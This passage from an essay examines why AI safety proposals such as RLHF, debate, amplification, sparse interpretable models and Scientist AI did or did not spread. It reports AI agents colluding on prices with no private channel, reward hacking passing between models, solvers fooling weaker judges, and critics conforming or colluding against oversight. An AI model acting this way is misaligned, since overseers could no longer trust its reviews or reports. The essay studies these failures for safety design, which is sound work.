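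| What changed in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Nothing; two identical patient sellers | 22% |
| One seller uses a smaller model | 21% |
| One seller cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One seller sees less market data | 7% |
| Five identical patient sellers | 3% |

Adding sellers didn't help at first. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, and the increase shrank only with four or five. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, which kept collusion stable. Buying critics of different sizes from one developer may therefore do little to prevent collusion. Giving them different goals and information looks more promising, and is closer to Drexler's idea of critics that compete to expose errors.

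Cutting off communication isn't a reliable substitute either, because agents that think alike may not need to communicate to coordinate. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, identical agents without a private channel still matched prices to the penny through a public listing. In another experiment, 18 of 30 copies independently chose the same name for a code branch.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking also spread between different models, from small open ones to stronger commercial ones. It could survive when a system combined several candidate solutions, and could lead the system to send more work to the agents that cheated. This is a serious concern for any design that picks the best of many plans.

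Diversity can also lower performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports a small trial of 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than similar teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers, with no coordinator, gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. A company that wants varied critics may therefore have to include some weaker models.

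The evidence is strongest for the memory condition, but only when the wipe is complete. It gives little support to developer diversity by itself. None of these experiments combined diversity, forgetting and critics who gain by exposing errors, and none had people choose among rival plans.

### An experiment with all the conditions

Researchers could test the conditions together, using a planner trained to insert one harmful step into half of its plans. Four critics would review each plan, and the researchers would run the approved plans in a sandbox. The harmless plans would reveal any critics that reject everything.

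The researchers would vary three things. The critics could all be copies of one of three developers' models, or a mixture of the three, which gives four options. Their memories could persist or be erased after each plan. They could be rewarded for exposing real faults or for getting the team's plans approved. Testing every combination requires 16 kinds of team. The single-model teams would help show whether a mixed team does well only because it includes one unusually honest model.

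If the researchers tested each kind of team on 1,000 plans, half of them harmful, they could estimate the percentage of harmful plans that got through with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That would take 16,000 plans in total. With five agents per team, that means 80,000 agent sessions, about four times as many as Vaid counted, and the sessions would probably be longer.

Each critic should also review the same plans alone. A critic that misses the harmful step when working alone has a blind spot, while one that reports it alone but stays silent in the team is conforming or colluding, which Drexler's conditions are supposed to prevent. If his argument is right, this silence should be rarest among varied critics that keep no memory between jobs and are rewarded for exposing faults. If copies of one model did just as well under the same memory and reward rules, developers could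 get the same benefit without using different models.

The baseline would be a single agent with the same total budget, permissions and time limits. For a smaller set of plans, people could choose among several approved alternatives, so that researchers could measure whether the people choosing catch harm that the critics miss.

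## Whether demonstration decided the outcome

Companies might carry on as before even if varied critics with short memories caught far more harmful plans. If demonstrations decide which safety ideas spread, other demonstrated ideas should have spread too. AI debate and iterated amplification are good test cases because OpenAI researchers published both in 2018, a year after the first large RLHF experiment. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all three papers, so differences in talent or employer explain little of how far each idea spread.

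### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

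Suppose one system, Alice, states how many primes there are up to about a million. The judge has time to test one number but not all of them. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. She splits that half in two, again giving a count for each part, and Bob points again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

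The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one, then they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images, even though the liar could pick the most effective of nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent.

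This showed that the mechanism could work, but the debaters were not trained models. They chose pixels by searching through possible games, and they used no language. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but acknowledged that dialogue models were still far from human performance. Models that could argue well enough were years away.

Later results were uneven. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges did better with two debaters than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and judges. Debate again beat consultancy when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But on tasks where the debaters had no information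 that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone, which takes less compute.

The closest thing to a comparable demonstration is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In the standard version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The researchers withheld the correct answers from both kinds of training and used them to detect when the solver was fooling the judge.

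Standard training peaked at 72.6 per cent correct on new problems, then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. Debate peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between standard training and that result. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

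Debate training was slower, partly because half of each batch went to the critic. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain real errors.

Evidence about judges is mixed too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, only modestly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single adviser produced no gain. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79, a drop that may be due to chance.

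*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, although all four did worse as the supervised system got stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched how debate could support a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Besides a skilled debater, the argument needs training that explores enough possible behaviour and continues after release.

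Kenton's team said its results made debate look more feasible. By then, companies had been using RLHF in products for more than four years.

### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) started from the idea that a person can often split a question they can't answer into easier ones. The person, H, passes the easier questions to copies of a model, X, and combines the replies. X then learns to imitate this team, written Amplify^H(X), and the improved X makes the next team better. If every question splits in two, ten levels of splitting would in principle let one model imitate about a thousand people working together.

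The experiment used five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed program stood in for the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the program was written to split every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can do this for real problems, as Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged.

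In 2023, *Appendices to the live agendas* listed amplification and debate in a "Graveyard". By its account, amplification had turned into work on critiques and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge other systems, and debate was continuing under other names.

Both cases refute the looser version of the claim about demonstrations, that a working prototype with an impressive numerical result is enough. They do not refute the strict version, because in 2018 both ideas had small prototypes but neither had been tested against the standard method on realistic work.

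### Networks built to be readable

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a harder case for the claim, because their developers measured both the benefit and the drawback. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which may let people trace what it does.

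The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched each network for the smallest part that could do each task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This led to the prediction that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The model did make this error, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure by reading the mechanism is much of what Conjecture wanted from cognitive emulation, and in this case anyone could download the models and check the result.

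Gao and colleagues' models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. OpenAI's RLHF training had added less than 2 per cent to the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Gao and colleagues concluded that their models were "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hoped instead to build a series of readable research models, up to the level of GPT-3.

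Other researchers have used the models that way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists the extra computation and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as obstacles. The demonstration therefore led researchers to use the design, but it also gave companies a good reason not to build products on it.

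Designs that need less extra computation may do better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that moderately widening a network can offset another kind of extreme sparsity, in which few units are active at once. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) separated the work of a network's two main kinds of layer. This raised the loss of a tiny 29-million-parameter model by 2.5 to 8 per cent, depending on how strictly they kept components apart. If the scaling exponent is 0.05 and the loss has no floor, making up that difference would take about 1.6 to 4.7 times as much computation.

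The largest test is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before it predicts a word, the model rebuilds its internal state h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from about 33,000 named concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine, u comes from about 100,000 concepts the model found during training, and ε is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the score of a possible next word y splits in the same way, where w_y is that word's list of weights:

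score(y) = w_y · k + w_y · u + w_y · ε

A user can see how much a concept contributed to a word and turn that concept down without retraining the model. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each prediction passes through the concepts.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the model with ordinary ones on seven tests, two of them in mathematics. The last column excludes the mathematics tests.

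| Model | Training computation | Average, seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling beats two of the ordinary models overall but comes last when the mathematics tests are excluded. Its advantage in mathematics may come from a later stage of training on extra code and mathematics rather than from its design. The other models also all used more computation, so the table can't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance.

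The technical report of the same name has a better comparison. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. The versions with concepts did slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale. This is good evidence of a low alignment tax, at least up to the largest scale tested.

A LessWrong post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to display labelled concepts could make it look readable without those concepts causing its decisions. The sum above partly addresses this, because the concepts directly determine most of each word's score. But it doesn't show how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts, and any planning would happen there. The benchmark scores also don't show whether people can use the concepts to prevent harm. Steerling came out in 2026,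 so it's too early to say much about adoption.

### Other reasons a proposal might stall

The strongest rival explanation is probably that developers prefer methods that fit their existing training. RLHF improves a model that a company already has, whereas a weight-sparse model has to be trained from scratch. But debate can also be added as a stage of training, and Irving's team deliberately left the structure of the debating systems unrestricted, yet it still hasn't become standard. Developers also replace whole architectures when the gain is large enough, as they did when transformers displaced recurrent networks, then the dominant architecture in language work.

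Chips and software could also make replacement harder. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas can win because they suit the available tools, not because they are better. Weight-sparse models are an example. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of a million weights needs only about 1,000 multiplications, but a chip designed for full blocks does all million. Gao and colleagues thought special software could help, but they expected a fundamental gap in efficiency to remain. This explanation doesn't apply to Drexler's open agency model, which runs on ordinary language models and chips.

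Developers may also adopt methods because customers notice the benefits immediately. InstructGPT's customers got better answers, while a user of the open agency model might mainly notice a longer wait. Filters against misuse are a counterexample, since they don't benefit most customers and occasionally block harmless requests. The leading companies use them anyway, to protect the public and their own reputations. These filters are also added around a finished model, which supports the explanation based on fit.

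Vagueness hurt cognitive emulation, which readers compared to a wish. Debate had precise rules and a mathematical theorem in 2018, but that wasn't enough. OAA won funding while it was still a sketch. A vague proposal can attract people who want to work out the details, but a company can't put it into a product.

Secrecy hurt Conjecture, but Drexler published everything and developers still didn't build his designs as he described. The leading AI companies also keep much of their training secret, yet they have many imitators because people can see how well their products work.

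Appearing too early or too late could hurt a proposal. Cognitive emulation and the open agency model appeared three months after ChatGPT, when companies were already committed to scaling. But Constitutional AI came out in the same month as OAA and went into use, and CAIS appeared before companies had made that commitment. Debate was proposed before the models it needed existed.

A small budget explains why nobody built a frontier-sized rival, but it doesn't adequately explain why there was no small test. A lack of money limited Conjecture, but the first RLHF experiments were cheap, and OAA has had a much larger budget and still hasn't produced the demonstration its backers wanted.

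### Five traits of ideas that spread

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers identified five traits that affect how fast people adopt an innovation: its advantage over what they already use, its compatibility with their habits and equipment, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see its results. The entries below are judgements about each proposal as it stood when developers might have adopted it.

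| Trait | RLHF | CAIS | Open agency model | OAA | CoEm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Replies people prefer | Unclear once general models improved | Visible plans, but higher running costs | Proofs of safety, if the world model is right | Readable reasoning, but slower progress |
| Compatibility | High; extends a finished model | Low; expects many separate systems | High; uses existing models | Low; needs a formal world model | Partial; uses some existing models |
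| Complexity | Moderate | High | Moderate | Very high | Unknown outside Conjecture |
| Ease of trying | High; works on small models | Parts only | High from 2023 | Toy problems only | Low; method secret |
| Visible results | Published scores, then ChatGPT | Broad trends in the industry | None for the full design | Partial tools and proofs | No published scores |

Demonstrations mainly affect the last two rows. RLHF does well in nearly every row, so its success can't show which trait mattered most. Five proposals are also too few to distinguish between seven or eight explanations that often predict the same outcome.

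The open agency model is the most informative case because it was compatible and easy to try but had no visible results. Developers later divided work among agents, which tests showed improved performance on some tasks. They were slower to adopt independent critics from several companies and human choice among rival plans, whose safety benefits nobody had measured. This difference supports the claim about demonstrations better than anything in the record of CAIS or CoEm does. Customer value explains it equally well, though, since the parts developers adopted were also the ones that helped customers.

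### Whether neglect came first

A proposal's weakness may also explain both why it has no prototype and why developers did not adopt it. Suppose five of ten proposals are sound, and funders back four of those and one of the others. Only the five funded proposals get prototypes, and developers eventually adopt all the sound proposals and none of the others. They would then have adopted 80 per cent of the proposals with prototypes and 20 per cent of those without, even though prototypes had no effect on adoption.

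Yearly surveys give some idea of what people were working on. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, appeared in 2023 because the field had no shared record of which ideas people had abandoned or renamed. The surveys are rough. Their compilers spent about an hour on each entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and about two hours the following year.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to the end of November 2025 and includes these agendas:

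| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models after pretraining, as RLHF does | Over 500, including related work | 16 |
| Sparse coding, which looks for readable features inside models | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control, which limits harm from models nobody trusts | 5–50 | 22 |
| Debate | No estimate | 6 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, including OAA's successors | 10–100 | 5 |
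| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |

CAIS, Drexler's open agency model and cognitive emulation have no agenda of their own in the 2025 list. Their absence is consistent with neglect being either a cause or a result of the missing demonstrations. The number of outputs isn't much help either, because company teams never publish much of their work, and a listed output may be a theory or an argument rather than an experiment.

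Debate was an abandoned agenda in 2023 but an active one with six outputs in 2025, and this revival came before Google DeepMind's strongest training result. As with OAA, interest came before the experiments and led to their funding.

With RLHF, a few researchers believed in the idea enough to run a cheap experiment, and the results helped justify a larger one. This suggests that the cost of the first informative test matters a great deal. OAA couldn't get far without new mathematical tools, whereas someone could have tested several of Drexler's open agency claims for a few thousand dollars in 2023. Money probably doesn't explain why those claims went untested, though few people may have cared enough to test them.

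### Scientist AI as a test

These explanations can also be used to predict the outcome of a newer case, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had nearly $30 million in funding and 15 researchers. According to LawZero, the work began after Bengio changed direction in 2023 in response to rapid progress at private companies.

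In a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency consists of intelligence, goals, and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They want to limit goals and affordances while making the system as intelligent as possible. If someone asked a Scientist AI whether a new drug will damage the liver, it would give a probability and its reasons. It wouldn't order the tests or have a stake in the drug's success.

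On 2 July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework and a formal safety case for a predictor with no hidden agenda. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources that would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, described a modest nonprofit that felt like a startup. LawZero's July announcements reported no scores against a standard model.

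| If this matters most | What should happen to Scientist AI | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable demonstration | Developers wait for one, then take the design up | Theory published; evaluation at scale still ahead |
| Fit with existing systems | It spreads as an addition to other models before it replaces any | Possible as a monitor; harder as a replacement |
| Value to customers | It struggles wherever customers want agents | Limits on acting are central to the design |
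| Precision | The new framework attracts other builders | A formal argument to examine |
| Openness | Outsiders test and improve it | Papers public |
| Timing | Established agents make entry difficult | Launched more than two years after ChatGPT |
| Money | LawZero can afford a prototype but not a frontier model | Nearly $30 million at launch, then donated computing |
| Chips and software | It gains ground only if it runs efficiently on standard chips | Nvidia resources; efficiency still to be shown |

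A prototype should be affordable. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per word fragment. Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion fragments, would have taken about 6.5 × 10²² operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need roughly 45,000 hours to do this, which would cost a little over $100,000 at $2.50 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would cost much more, but $30 million could cover a test at this size.

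Bengio has suggested that a Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, estimating whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk were too high. This use makes a fair test easier to design. LawZero could give its predictor and an ordinary language model the same budget to review an agent's actions, then count the harmful actions each one let through and the harmless ones it blocked. It could also reward the agent for getting past the reviewer, since a predictor that is accurate when nothing is trying to deceive it may still be easy to fool.

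If the predictor clearly won at a similar cost and companies started using it, that would be the best support since RLHF for the claim about demonstrations. If companies used it only as a guardrail, that would suggest that fit with existing systems mattered, because they would be adding the predictor to their agents while keeping the agents. If they didn't use it at all despite a clear win, the lack of demonstrations would look like a much weaker explanation for what happened to the earlier proposals.
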